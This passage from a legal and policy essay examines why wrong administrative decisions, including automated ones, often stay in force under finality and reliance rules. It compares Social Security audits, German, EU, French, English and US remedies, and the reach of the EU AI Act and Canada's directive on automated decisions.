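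Afane and colleagues tested AI on deciding claims, not on reviewing old ones. Missing facts are likely to be a bigger problem for an auditor, because old files often have gaps and the people who could fill them may have moved or forgotten. A model that confidently decides what the result should have been from an incomplete file could replace one wrong decision with another. An AI reviewer should therefore be able to say that the file doesn't settle the question, and the overseer should count those cases separately.

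The savings could be large if the AI is accurate enough. In Chohlas-Wood's simulation of SNAP, relying on risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as combining them with AI flags that pointed reviewers to specific discrepancies. The simulation assumes that AI would flag 80% of detectable errors and that 80% of its flags would be right. Nobody has shown that a real system can reach that accuracy on SNAP files, and Chohlas-Wood calls the technology's effectiveness there largely unproven. Even an excellent model could not detect an unreported job if the documents contained no sign of it.

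The Social Security Administration uses a tool called Insight to check draft decisions for more than 30 kinds of quality flag. Some flags mark simple errors, such as a citation of a nonexistent regulation. Others use machine learning to look for contradictions, such as a finding that a claimant can do a job that the same decision rules out because of their impairment. The agency associated Insight with fewer errors and faster work, but Ho and colleagues note the lack of a rigorous evaluation. ACUS recommends that such tools support human reviewers' judgment without displacing it. Reviewers should also check a random sample of the decisions the AI passed, because the flagged cases reveal its false alarms but not how many errors it misses.

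## Why a wrong decision may stay in force

Unemployment investigators in the United States enter code 13 when the state knows it overpaid someone but a rule forbids it to act on the overpayment. Such rules rest on two principles, finality and reliance. Either can keep a wrong decision in force, but they protect different things, and one can apply in a person's favor when the other does not.

### Finality and reliance

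Finality is the rule that a decision binds after a certain point even if it was wrong. The decision then binds both the agency and the person, whichever of them the error favoured. The US Social Security Administration compared finality to a statute of limitations, the deadline for bringing a lawsuit, when it replied to *Administrative Finality in the Old-Age, Survivors and Disability Insurance Program*, a 2007 audit by its Office of the Inspector General.

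A reliance interest is a person's interest in keeping something that an official decision allowed them to have and that they have arranged their affairs around. It exists only if the person trusted the decision and, because of it, took a step that would be hard to reverse.

Suppose an agency awards Ana a pension that is $100 a month too high, and she signs a lease she could not otherwise afford. The same agency wrongly refuses Ben a pension. Five years later an auditor finds both errors. Finality keeps both decisions in force, and reliance is a further reason to keep Ana's but not Ben's. Ben may also have planned around his refusal, perhaps by selling his car, but paying him now would not upset those plans. If Ana had instead left the extra money in a savings account, finality would still protect her award, but she would hardly have relied on it.

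Finality also begins on a date fixed by law, while reliance can begin the day the decision letter arrives. In *Moskal v Poland* (2009), a mother left her job after the authorities granted her an early-retirement pension to care for her sick child. Ten months later, they decided that the child's condition did not qualify and revoked the pension. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that authorities must be able to correct their own mistakes, even negligent ones, but found that this correction had violated her property rights because it placed too much of the burden on her.

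### The argument for leaving errors in place

The case for letting a wrong decision stand usually combines four claims:

1. People plan their lives around official decisions.
2. The state made the mistake, so the state should bear the cost.
3. Undoing the decision would harm the person more than leaving it would harm anyone else.
4. An agency that had to reopen every doubtful decision would have no time for new ones.

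How much people plan around a decision depends on what it gave them. One man in the 2007 audit received about $6,874 too much over 25 years because his earnings record for 1981 was too high. That is about $23 a month, and few people would sign a lease because of it. But the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Significance of Administrative Finality in the Social Security Administration's Programs* (2012) describes a widow who was receiving $870 a month too much, and she could well have lost her home without it. A fixed deadline treats the two cases alike. The agency does not have to find out how each person used the money, but the deadline also protects people who made no plans around it.

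The claim about fault explains why almost every finality rule has an exception for fraud. Someone who lied to get a benefit cannot complain that the state should have known better. But the claim applies equally to errors that hurt people. If the state should bear the cost of its own mistakes, it should pay Ben what it wrongly refused him.

Whether undoing a decision does more harm than leaving it in place depends on how it is undone. Demanding back twenty years of overpayments from a pensioner who has spent them could ruin her. Reducing her next payment, after giving her notice, is much milder. In 2007 the Inspector General asked only for this second kind of correction, and complained that the agency had responded by warning of the hardship of going back more than four years. Correcting the error in Ben's case would cause him no such hardship, because he would receive money. But correcting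 a wrong refusal can do harm when someone else has gained from it. If an agency wrongly strikes a family off a housing list and gives the flat to the next family, the new tenants' reliance on that decision is a reason to let it stand, since reversing it could mean evicting people who did nothing wrong.

The remaining claim concerns the agency's workload and, unlike the other three, applies to favourable and unfavourable errors alike. So does closure, the general interest in ending disputes while people still remember the facts and have the documents. These are the only two reasons for leaving a mistaken refusal or debt in place, and closure is worth little to someone who has paid a debt they never owed. The cost of reopening decisions could also be measured. In 2007 the Social Security Administration said that correcting old errors would bring "significant operational costs", but five years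 later it still had not analysed what those costs would be, according to its Office of the Inspector General.

### The Social Security rules

The Social Security Administration runs two large programmes with different finality rules. Old-Age, Survivors and Disability Insurance (OASDI) pays benefits based on a worker's earnings record. Supplemental Security Income (SSI) tops up the income of elderly, blind or disabled people who have very little. The agency's *§ 404.988. Conditions for reopening* covers OASDI, and its *§ 416.1488. Conditions for reopening* (1980) covers SSI. Both rules count time from the date of the notice of the original decision.

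| Ground for reopening | OASDI | SSI |
|---|---|---|
| Any reason | Within 12 months | Within 12 months |
| Good cause | Within four years | Within two years |
| Fraud or similar fault | At any time | At any time |
| Clerical error, or error on the face of the evidence, that disadvantaged the person | At any time | No separate ground |
| Nine special situations, such as a worker presumed dead who turns out to be alive | At any time | No separate ground |

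"Similar fault" covers people who knowingly gave false or incomplete information, or hid something that mattered. The Social Security Administration's *Time Limit for Reopening Final Determinations and Decisions* defines good cause as new and material evidence, a clerical error, or evidence already considered that clearly shows a mistake. The Social Security Administration (2017) also instructs its hearing judges that a change in how the agency or the courts interpret the law is not good cause. If an automated system applies a rule that misstates the law, the error may come to light only when a court rejects the agency's reading. By then, most of the people affected may be past the 12 months in which the agency can reopen a case for any reason.

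The OASDI rule partly reflects the difference between Ana and Ben. If the agency misread a document in Ben's file, it can correct the refusal decades later, whereas the same mistake in Ana's favour becomes permanent after four years. But the agency can correct Ben's refusal that late only if the error is clerical or appears on the face of the evidence it considered at the time. So if Ben finds a missing payslip in the sixth year, the agency generally cannot act on it.

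SSI claimants lack even this protection, although they are the poorest people the agency serves. In one case from the 2012 report, a woman's benefit was too low because the agency had overestimated her earnings for two years. She might have been due another $1,019, but the auditors found the error too late. The agency explains the stricter SSI rule by saying that it reassesses eligibility every month and so has more chances to correct the record.

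Staff who start investigating before the deadline may still change the decision after it, as long as they pursue the investigation diligently. The agency presumes they did if they finish within six months. If they were not diligent, they can make only changes that favour the claimant.

### "Even though we know it is wrong"

Most finality rules stop an agency from revisiting past decisions, but the OASDI rule also fixes future payments. In SSI, the agency treats each month's payment as a new decision, so it can correct the amount once it finds an error. In OASDI, the original award covers every later month, so if staff cannot reopen it, they cannot change the next payment either. In its 2013 notice *Rules of Administrative Finality*, which asked for public comments, the Social Security Administration told beneficiaries that if it had mistakenly awarded them too much, it would keep paying the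 larger amount "even though we know it is wrong". The payments continue until the person dies or an event requires a new decision, such as the switch from disability to retirement benefits.

This difference between the programmes comes from what the agency counts as a decision. Reliance cannot explain it, since an SSI recipient is at least as likely as a retired worker to depend on next month's payment.

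To measure the effect, the 2007 audit examined a random sample of 275 of the 77,969 people whose records showed that staff had applied finality. It found that 156 of them had received too much, usually because their records overstated their earnings. The auditors estimated from this that about 44,230 people had received $140.5 million too much, or roughly $3,200 each. They expected about 25,800 of these people to be overpaid another $49.8 million in future. The true totals may be higher, since the auditors excluded people who had already died and could not work out the effect for 99 of the 275.

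In 40 of the 156 cases, the agency had corrected the earnings record within four years of the award but had not recalculated the benefit in time. For example, it awarded one man a pension in 1991 and removed mistaken earnings from his record in 1994, but did not recalculate the pension until a year later. Staff then treated the pension as final, even though the agency had known about the error before the deadline. If the deadline runs from the original notice regardless of what the agency knew, the agency's own delay can make an error permanent.

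A 2018 audit dealt with people whose benefits the agency should have reduced because they also had pensions from jobs outside Social Security. It estimated that about 21,000 of them would go on receiving too much, at a cost of $46.4 million a year. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Administrative Finality Policy* (2021) brings this and earlier audits together, along with 14 years of recommendations:

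| Year | Recommendation | Agency's reply |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Consider correcting ongoing payments when staff find errors | Disagreed |
| 2012 | Evaluate the finality rules and consider collecting more debt | Agreed |
| 2016 | Finalise changes to the policy on future payments | Agreed |
| 2018 | Decide whether to allow correction of the overpayments linked to outside pensions | Agreed |
| 2019 | Finalise changes to the policy on future payments | Agreed |
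| 2021 | Make a decision and adopt a plan with milestones | Agreed |

Agreement did not lead to a new rule. The 2013 notice drew seven responses. Three opposed correcting ongoing payments and argued that the agency should focus on getting decisions right the first time. The other four did not address the question. A working group formed in 2017 also initially rejected the change. It worried about people who depended on a fixed monthly amount, the work of issuing revised decisions, and appeals that would add to a backlog of hearings. The agency later said it expected to implement changes by the end of 2022.

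By February 2026, the Social Security Administration's *FY27 Good Accounting Obligation in Government Act Report* (2026) no longer listed the 2021 recommendation as open. The reopening rule itself had not changed. As of August 2026, its published text still gave 2010 as the date of the last amendment. Congress largely settled the matter for the 21,000 people in the 2018 estimate through the Social Security Fairness Act, signed in January 2025. For benefits from January 2024 onward, the Act abolished the reductions that the agency had failed to apply, so most of those overpayments presumably became correct payments without anyone reopening a decision.

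Other US agencies show that an error in a final decision need not continue in future payments. The Railroad Retirement Board, which pays pensions to railway workers, can correct certain missed reductions in those pensions at any time, but the correction applies only to later months. When the Social Security Administration asked the Law Library of Congress for advice, the library quoted a legal encyclopedia's view that "no principle of administrative law consigns an agency to repeating a mistake into perpetuity".

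Finality, which the agency defends as a protection for beneficiaries, has protected people who were overpaid but can cost those who were underpaid a great deal. Across the audits listed in 2021, the agency left uncorrected an estimated $239 million in past overpayments and $432 million in past underpayments. These totals do not show the balance across the whole system, because the auditors chose which kinds of error to look for and two audits of widows and widowers account for nearly all of the underpayments.

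In a 2005 audit of SSI, the SSA Office of the Inspector General found that staff had not applied the finality rules consistently in most of the sampled cases. It estimated that staff had charged recipients with about $74.7 million in overpayments from before the two-year limit, without finding fraud or similar fault.

### How finality lowers the published error rate

US agencies must estimate and publish their improper payments, both overpayments and underpayments. According to its Office of the Inspector General, the Social Security Administration does not count past payments that finality protects, because it considers that it applied its rules correctly. Its published error rate is therefore lower than the share of money paid in the wrong amount.

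Suppose an agency pays out $1 billion, including $10 million in error, and it is too late to correct $4 million of the errors. The error rate is 1% if the agency counts every error and 0.6% if it leaves out those it can no longer correct, although the payments are no more accurate. Leaving them out also gives the agency less reason to look for errors promptly, because an overpayment that staff find in the third year counts against it, but one they find in the fifth year may not.

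The known effect at Social Security is small. The two 2018 audits in the Inspector General's list projected about $56 million a year in continuing errors, less than 0.01% of the more than $1 trillion OASDI paid out in fiscal year 2020. Those audits covered only a few kinds of error, so the full figure is probably higher. It is unclear how long the agency has counted this way, because the 2012 report described the figures for fiscal year 2010 as including cases where staff had applied finality. Either the practice changed or the auditors described it differently.

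Unemployment insurance avoids this problem because its investigators also record protected errors. The agency can therefore calculate how often it paid the wrong amount and how often it could still correct the error.

### Germany: weighing reliance case by case

Under section 48 of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may withdraw an unlawful decision even after the deadline for challenging it has passed, with effect for the future or the past. If the decision benefited the person, the authority must first consider whether their reliance on it deserves protection, but the section doesn't require this for decisions that burdened them.

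For money and similar benefits, the authority may not withdraw the decision to the extent that the person trusted it and their trust outweighs the public interest in correcting it. The person usually deserves protection if they have spent the money or made arrangements that they cannot reasonably be expected to undo. They cannot claim protection if they obtained the decision by deception or with substantially incorrect information, or if they knew it was unlawful or failed to notice through gross negligence. The authority could therefore reach a different result if Ana had signed a lease than if she had put the money in a savings account. It could also let her keep the past payments and reduce future ones.

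When an unlawful decision does not grant money, as with a building permit, the authority may instead withdraw it and compensate the holder for what they lost by relying on it.

The authority has one year to withdraw a favourable decision, unless the person obtained it by deception, threats or bribery. The year begins when the authority learns of the facts that justify withdrawal, and Germany's Federal Administrative Court has held that the authority must also have recognised that the decision was unlawful. This is almost the reverse of the OASDI rule, because a German authority can act on an old error it has just discovered but loses that power if it knows about the error and does nothing for a year.

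Most German social benefits come under a separate statute, Book X of the Social Code, which is even more generous to people who were wrongly refused. Under section 44, an authority that wrongly withheld a benefit must withdraw the refusal even after the time for appeal has run out, and it generally owes up to four years of back payments. In Germany, Ben would get his pension and most of the money he had missed.

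This approach takes more work for each case, because an official has to find out what the person knew and did. It is also less predictable for the person, who may not know whether they can keep a payment until the authority has weighed their circumstances.

### European limits on reopening

The Court of Justice of the European Union has considered when an authority must reopen a final decision that rests on a misreading of EU law. In *Kühne & Heitz* (2004), a Dutch poultry exporter had repaid export subsidies after the authorities put its chicken parts in a different customs category. A Dutch court of last resort rejected its challenge in 1991 without asking the Court of Justice how to read the customs rules. Three years later, in another company's case, the Court of Justice interpreted those rules in a way that supported the exporter.

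The Court began from the position that EU law does not in principle require authorities to reopen final decisions. It then held that an authority must re-examine one if four conditions are met:

- National law gives the authority the power to reopen it.
- The decision became final because a court of last resort upheld it.
- A later ruling by the Court of Justice shows that the national court misinterpreted EU law, and the national court had not referred the question.
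- The person complained to the authority immediately after learning of that ruling.

Even then, the authority must not harm the interests of third parties. In *Kempter* (2008), the Court added that the person need not have raised the point of EU law in the original case, and that member states may set reasonable time limits for such requests. *Kühne & Heitz* does not help people who never appealed, and most people who receive a wrong letter from a public body never do. Still, under the judgment, a later correction of the law is a reason to look again at an old decision, whereas the Social Security Administration does not accept such a correction as good cause.

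The European Court of Human Rights has more often dealt with states that reopened too much. In *Brumărescu v Romania* (1999), a Romanian court had ruled that the state unlawfully nationalised a family's house in 1950, and had ordered its return. Nobody appealed, but Romania's Procurator-General could challenge final judgments without any time limit, and the Supreme Court quashed the ruling at his request. The European Court held that this violated the right to a fair hearing, because legal certainty requires final judgments to stay final. It reached the same conclusion in *Ryabykh v Russia* (2003), where a woman had won compensation for savings that had lost their value, and the president of a higher court then had the judgment overturned. The European Court said that higher courts may correct fundamental defects, but may not reopen a case merely because a second view of it is possible.

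Both cases concern court judgments, which usually have stronger protection than an agency's decisions. In both, the person had won and the state reopened the case against them. They are strong authority for leaving Ana's award alone if a court has confirmed it, and much weaker authority for telling Ben that his refusal must stand for the sake of legal certainty. (Some countries allow an appeal in the interest of the law, which corrects the legal point but leaves the parties' result as it was.)

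### Whether automation changes the balance

Finality rules date from a time when clerks recalculated benefits by hand. The Social Security Administration told its Office of the Inspector General that it had adopted the four-year limit in 1949 partly to control its workload. The Office replied that computers now did much of that work. One system already checked the earnings of every retired, disabled and deceased worker each year for benefits that needed recalculating, so the cost of changing the amounts might be insignificant.

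This reply is persuasive about the cost of recalculation, but each person whose payment falls also needs a notice and a chance to appeal. In September 2020, appeal hearings at the agency were taking 355 days on average. Software can recalculate 20,000 pensions in an afternoon and leave the agency with thousands of disputes. People whose payments rise have much less reason to appeal, so automation weakens the cost argument most for refusals, underpayments and mistaken debts, where cost was the main reason for leaving the error alone.

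Reopening every affected decision is also simpler when the error is in code. An agency that reopens 10,000 separate human judgments has to read 10,000 files, but if the same faulty line of code affected all 10,000 people, it has one legal question to answer and a list of accounts to adjust. Sometimes the legislature instead declares the unlawful decisions valid, as Australia's has done.

However, recalculation is easy only with good records. In more than a third of the sampled cases in 2007, the auditors could not work out what finality had cost because nobody had documented why staff applied it. A computer also cannot determine from a payment record whether someone has spent or saved the money. A German authority that wanted to withdraw 10,000 overpayments could calculate the amounts automatically but would still have to weigh each person's reliance.

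Recalculating a decision with a trained model may not produce a right answer. If a newer model would have refused a visa that an older one recommended granting, the disagreement may be only a second opinion, which the Strasbourg court found in *Ryabykh* to be insufficient grounds for reopening a case. An agency that reopened old cases whenever it upgraded its model would leave people unable to rely on its decisions. To reopen a case, it would need independent evidence that the old result was wrong, such as a false entry in the file or an unlawful criterion.

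### When a letter is not a decision

Finality and most protections for reliance assume that somebody made a decision. The Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) shows what can happen when a court finds that nobody did. Mr Pintarich owed tax and interest. A tax officer entered some details into a template system, which produced a letter offering to settle the debt, including interest, for a lump sum of about $839,000. He paid by the deadline. The tax office later told him that he still owed interest and that the letter had been sent by mistake.

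He argued that the letter recorded a decision to waive the rest of the interest. Two of the three judges disagreed, because the officer had never made up his mind to waive anything. Justice Kerr dissented because he thought the law had to adapt to automated decisions, and that an authority should not be able to disown what it had plainly communicated as its decision.

Mr Pintarich had a good claim to reliance in the ordinary sense, because an official letter stated what he should pay and he paid it. But in the majority's view no decision had been made, so the tax office did not have to reopen one or show that the public interest outweighed his reliance. The error in his favour might have bound the office if it had come from an official's considered judgment rather than a template.

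The reasoning could also work against an agency, because if an automated refusal is not a decision, the agency cannot easily claim that the refusal became final when the time for appeal ran out. Legislatures can avoid this uncertainty by stating that a computer's output counts as the agency's decision, as several Australian statutes do. Since 2017, Germany has allowed fully automated administrative decisions where a legal provision permits them and the law leaves no discretion or room for judgment. The ordinary rules on deadlines and withdrawal, including section 48, apply to these decisions as they do to an official's.

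## Findings of error that leave the outcome alone

When a wrong decision stays in force because it is final or because people have relied on it, a formal finding can still establish that it was wrong. Courts made such findings long before computers made decisions, and auditors and AI regulators now make similar ones. The findings differ in who can request them and in whether the original outcome is protected permanently, protected for now, or not examined.

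| Type of finding | Who can start it | Who must follow it | Original outcome | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal in the interest of the law (France) | Chief prosecutor at the highest court | Nobody formally, though lower courts usually do | Stands, although the court annuls the ruling | Correct the law |
| Attorney General's reference (England and Wales) | Attorney General | Lower courts, in practice | Acquittal stands | Settle the law for later trials |
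| Declaration of unlawfulness | Someone with enough interest in the matter | The authority in the case | Stands unless the authority changes it | State the legal position |
| Error of law without setting aside (UK) | Either party, with permission | Lower tribunals, on the point of law | Stands | Resolve an appeal when reversal would serve no purpose |
| Remand without vacatur (US) | Someone the agency's action has harmed | The agency, which must reconsider | Stands for now | Repair a decision without disruption |
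| Public audit report | The auditor | Nobody | Stands, often unexamined | Inform parliament and improve administration |

### France: an annulled judgment that still binds

The Cour de cassation is France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, and its chief prosecutor mainly advises the judges on the law. If a lower criminal court gives a final ruling that breaks the law and neither side appeals in time, the chief prosecutor may still appeal, however late. If that appeal succeeds, the court annuls the ruling, but *Article 621 of the French Code of Criminal Procedure*, as published by French Business Law, bars the parties from relying on the annulment or using it to resist enforcement. Suppose a court misreads a statute and fines a man who then misses the deadline to appeal. The chief prosecutor could have the conviction annulled, but the man would still have to pay the fine.

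He would do better under a different procedure, set out in French Business Law's *Article 620 of the French Code of Criminal Procedure*. Under it, the chief prosecutor acts on a formal order from the Minister of Justice, and the article does not ban relying on the result. French courts have allowed these annulments to help a convicted person but not to harm one.

Article 17 of a 1967 law on the Cour de cassation provides for an appeal in the interest of the law in civil cases too. The French Sénat, in a report from its 1990–91 session, gave its purpose as helping courts interpret the law uniformly. The best-known example is a surrogacy case that the Cour de cassation (1991) decided in full assembly. A married woman could not have children, so her husband donated sperm and another woman bore the child and gave it up at birth. In June 1990, the Paris Court of Appeal let the wife adopt the child.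 It considered surrogacy lawful given current technology and morality, and thought the adoption was good for the child, who had lived with the couple almost since birth.

The Cour de cassation disagreed. According to the translation in the University of Texas School of Law's *Procureur-général v. Cassation*, it held that people cannot make contracts about the human body or a person's civil status, and that the adoption, as the last step in such a contract, was an abuse of the institution of adoption. The court annulled the Paris ruling "purely in the interest of the law" and did not send the case back, so the wife remained the child's legal mother.

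Parliament later wrote the court's position into the Civil Code, which now makes surrogacy agreements void, and in 2003 the court upheld a refusal to authorise the adoption of another surrogate's child. Two children in similar positions got opposite results because only the first adoption was granted before the correction. (French courts have since become more flexible about surrogate births abroad.) Leaving the first adoption in place is easy to defend, as the child had done nothing wrong and reversal would have deprived the child of a legal parent. The same procedure is much harder to defend when it leaves a man paying a fine that the country's highest court has found unlawful.

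### England: an opinion after an acquittal

In England and Wales, prosecutors generally cannot appeal against a jury's acquittal. But section 36 of the Criminal Justice Act 1972 (*Part III Miscellaneous Provisions*) lets the Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, ask the Court of Appeal for its opinion on a point of law that arose in the trial. The court can refer the question to the Supreme Court. The answer does not affect the trial or the acquittal. Ireland's *Criminal Justice Act 2006* (Irish Statute Book, 2006) sets out a similar procedure, in which the question goes to the Irish Supreme Court "without prejudice to the verdict".

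A reference from 1975 concerned a defendant accused of secretly adding spirits to a friend's drinks, knowing that the friend would soon drive home. A court convicted the friend of driving over the limit. The trial judge threw out the case against the defendant because he and the friend had no shared intention. The Court of Appeal said this was a mistake, since a person can bring about someone else's offence without that person knowing. The defendant stayed acquitted, but later defendants who spiked a driver's drink could expect a different ruling.

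The Crown Prosecution Service's *Attorney General's Reference on a Point of Law*, guidance last updated in 2022, limits the procedure to clear rulings on points of practical importance that other courts are likely to follow. Prosecutors should not use it for theoretical questions or for disputes about the strength of the evidence. They also should not refer a ruling that plainly contradicts existing authority, because the law is already clear. The cancellation of Mr D's visa, which the Ombudsman found unlawful, would not have qualified, because the fault was in the record and not in an unsettled point of law. Most errors in automated decisions are probably of this kind, and an overseer who flags them is usually applying known law to a case rather than settling the law.

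Two features of the English procedure would be useful in other kinds of oversight. The first is a way to get opposing arguments heard. Someone who cannot lose their acquittal has little reason to argue, and a court that hears only the Attorney General may get the law wrong. The acquitted person can therefore take part through a lawyer and recover some expenses from public funds. If nobody represents them, the court will usually ask for an independent advocate to test the Attorney General's arguments. The second feature is anonymity. The draft reference leaves out the person's name, and the court should keep their identity secret unless they agree otherwise. A flag on a benefit decision could likewise show what went wrong without identifying the claimant.

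The Crown Prosecution Service says references became rare after 2005, when prosecutors gained the right to appeal against many rulings before the jury gives its verdict, but some are still made. In January 2022 a jury acquitted four people of criminal damage for pulling down a statue of the slave trader Edward Colston in Bristol. The Attorney General referred the case, and in September the Court of Appeal ruled that human rights law does not protect protesters who cause significant damage of that kind. The four acquittals stood, though anonymity was of little use to the defendants because their names had already been widely reported. A finding that leaves the outcome intact can still be unwelcome to the people concerned, as it was here, because the court said publicly that the jury should not have considered one of their defences.

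### Declarations of unlawfulness

An English court that finds an official decision unlawful can quash it. It can also make a declaration, which states that the decision was unlawful and orders nothing. When the court does only this, lawyers call it a bare declaration.

Judges sometimes declare a decision unlawful without quashing it because too many people have already acted on it. In 2012 two students challenged the regulations that raised the maximum university tuition fee in England to £9,000 a year. The High Court held that the government had not fully complied with its equality duties in making them. The court declared the breach but let the fee increase go ahead, because universities and students had already planned the coming year around the new fees and quashing the regulations would have disrupted those plans.

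In other cases, nothing is left to undo. South Wales Police used live facial recognition to scan crowds for people on a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near the cameras in 2017 and 2018. In 2020 the Court of Appeal declared that the scanning had been unlawful, partly because the police had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The system had not matched Bridges to anyone, and the police had deleted his facial data almost at once, so no order could have changed what had happened to him. The police revised their policies and later resumed using the technology.

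A declaration protects the original outcome less firmly than a French appeal in the interest of the law, in which the parties cannot use the annulment. Someone who wins a declaration can ask the authority to decide again and can go back to court if it refuses, though most authorities comply without a second order.

The choice of remedy becomes harder when a court finds that an automated system treated one person unlawfully and has probably treated thousands of others the same way for years. Sales raised this problem in his 2025 lecture without claiming to solve it. He thought it was difficult to find a case in which a court had expected chaos and still granted the remedy, although judges have said that the law must be obeyed even if chaos follows. In several cases, courts had treated the public consequences as an extra reason to refuse. He suggested that courts might need to devise new orders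 that do justice to the claimant, give the authority time to deal with the other cases, and avoid scrapping an expensive system that generally works.

Since 2022, Parliament has allowed English courts to quash a decision from a future date only, or to limit the retrospective effect of quashing it. The law then treats the decision as valid for the period the court has protected. This protects the authority more than a declaration alone, which leaves the past decision unlawful and open to challenge. A prospective quashing order prevents that challenge, even by people who never knew about the case.

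### Errors that a tribunal can leave in place

The UK's Upper Tribunal hears appeals on points of law from the First-tier Tribunal, which handles disputes over benefits, immigration, tax and many other matters. Under section 12 of the Tribunals, Courts and Enforcement Act 2007, if the Upper Tribunal finds that the lower tribunal made an error of law, it "may (but need not)" set the decision aside. If it does, it must either send the case back or remake the decision itself.

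The usual reason for not setting a decision aside is that the error made no difference to the outcome. Suppose a First-tier Tribunal judge misreads one of the conditions for a disability benefit, but the claimant also fails another condition that the judge read correctly. The Upper Tribunal can correct the misreading and leave the refusal in place. Lower tribunals must then follow the corrected reading.

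This makes section 12 a poor model for flagging wrong outcomes. It applies only if a party has appealed with permission, so the case is still open, and the tribunal has full power to change the result. A body that audits old decisions has no such power, and it is looking for cases where the result itself was wrong. An auditor could still borrow the distinction between errors that changed the result and errors that did not. A report that counts every legal slip as a wrong decision will alarm many people whose payments were correct, so the report should count the two kinds of error separately and state how many cases nobody can classify.

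### Remand without vacatur

American federal courts could not copy the English reference, because the Constitution limits them to real disputes, which rules out advisory opinions. They can, however, find an agency's decision unlawful and leave it in force. A court that rejects a rule or order ordinarily vacates, or cancels, it. In a remand without vacatur, the court instead sends the rule or order back to the agency to fix and leaves it in effect in the meantime.

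The leading case is *Allied-Signal v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993). The commission charged nuclear companies annual fees to cover its budget. Allied-Signal, which processed uranium, objected that foreign competition prevented it from passing the cost on to its customers. The commission had exempted non-profit educational institutions partly because they could not pass on the cost, and had not properly explained why it treated Allied-Signal differently. The appeals court weighed how serious this defect was, and so how doubtful the commission's choice was, against the disruption of cancelling a rule that the commission might soon restore. The court left the fee in place because there was a real chance that the commission could justify it, and because cancelling it would have meant refunding money that the commission might have had no legal way to collect again.

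The first part of this test works poorly for a decision already known to be wrong. In *Allied-Signal* the court knew only that the reasons for the fee were inadequate, not whether the fee itself was right. When an auditor has recalculated a pension and found it $100 too low, the error is certain, so the test would support cancelling the decision. The part about disruption is easier to apply to AI decisions, particularly when thousands of people have relied on a system's output.

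Remand without vacatur is also meant to be temporary, but the test sets no deadline. In 2002 an appeals court in Washington rejected the legal basis for federal rules on what telephone companies paid one another for calls to internet providers. It left the rules in force so that the Federal Communications Commission could find a better basis. Six years later the commission had still not supplied one, and the companies that had won in court were still bound by the rules. The court then ordered the commission to supply a basis by a fixed date.

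### Auditors' reports on algorithms

Public auditors choose most of their own subjects and report to parliament. Their findings are not binding, but ministers and officials usually have to respond publicly.

In *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025), the Australian National Audit Office found that the tax office's arrangements for adopting AI were only partly effective. About three-quarters of the AI models in use had no completed data ethics assessment. The auditors made seven recommendations, including on governance and monitoring, and the tax office agreed to them.

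The audit examined the tax office's controls and did not establish whether any taxpayer had been treated wrongly. A missing ethics assessment does not show that a model selected the wrong people for a check or that anyone paid too much, and a completed one does not rule out either error. The Netherlands Court of Audit took a similar approach in 2022, when it tested nine government algorithms against a list of basic requirements and found that six fell short. Both audits flagged problems with systems rather than individual decisions, so a person who suspected an error in their own case would have learned little from them.

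This division of work is reasonable if somebody else checks the decisions. The investigators who audit US unemployment claims do that by working out the right payment in each sampled case. But readers can easily take a report that recommends better governance as a sign that past decisions were sound. An auditor could prevent this by stating how many decisions a system had influenced, over what period, and whether anyone had tested a sample of them.

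### What the EU AI Act requires when a system is faulty

Laws on AI add duties to fix or switch off faulty systems. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agency duties, which are enforced through an institution's own chain of command, from affected-person rights, which the person can invoke. This distinction helps show what the duties do for someone who already has a wrong decision. North Carolina's framework for responsible AI use, for example, directs state agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but expressly creates no enforceable right. An official who ignores this directive may have to answer to a superior, but the person who was not notified cannot enforce it.

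The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates high-risk systems most heavily, including many that public bodies use to decide on benefits, asylum and visas. Under Article 20, if a provider (whoever developed the system or had it developed) has reason to think that the system breaks the Act's requirements, it must immediately make the system comply, withdraw it, disable it or recall it. Under Article 26, if the system may present a risk, the organisation using it must suspend its use and inform the provider and the regulator. National market surveillance authorities can also order corrections.

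None of these duties applies to decisions the system has already made. Even a recall, which the Act defines as getting the system back to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling it, leaves those decisions unchanged. If a benefits office switches off a discriminatory model in March, the refusals it issued in February stay in force until someone reopens them under another law. The Act doesn't require the office to search for the people affected either. It requires providers and users to keep the system's automatic logs, but only for a minimum of six months, so the evidence for older decisions may be gone by the time anyone looks.

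Article 85 lets anyone who has grounds to believe that somebody has broken the Act complain to a market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work of policing AI systems, but it has no duty to decide the complaint. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects them and that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it does not have to change the decision or say whether it was right.

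An explanation can help someone who still has time to appeal, but it may only confirm what a person with a settled outcome already suspected. EU data protection law goes further for fully automated decisions, requiring safeguards that can include a right to contest the result.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). These duties, which include Article 20, now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as benefits and migration, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Articles 85 and 86 are in a different chapter, which was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. However, Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk were also postponed. A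 person who asked for an explanation today could therefore face a dispute over whether the right has any practical effect before December 2027. The 2024 text also gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring older high-risk systems into line.

Many of the failures described so far would fall outside the Act, because its definition of AI excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. The income averaging behind Robodebt was one such system, and the process that cancelled Mr D's visa appears to have been another.

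### Canada and the United States

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, covers federal systems that make administrative decisions about people or help officials make them. It applies to rule-based systems as well as trained models, so it would cover a process like the one in Mr D's case. Departments must assess a system's likely impact before using it, explain decisions to the people concerned, and monitor the results for unintended outcomes. They must also tell people about any available way to challenge a decision, but the directive does not create new ones, so a department has none to tell them about if the time for appeal has passed.

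A department that uses proprietary software must obtain and safeguard every released version, and the government must keep the right to test those versions for an audit, investigation or court case. An auditor could then rerun a decision from several years ago in the software that made it. If the test shows that the decision was wrong, neither the auditor nor the department has to change it.

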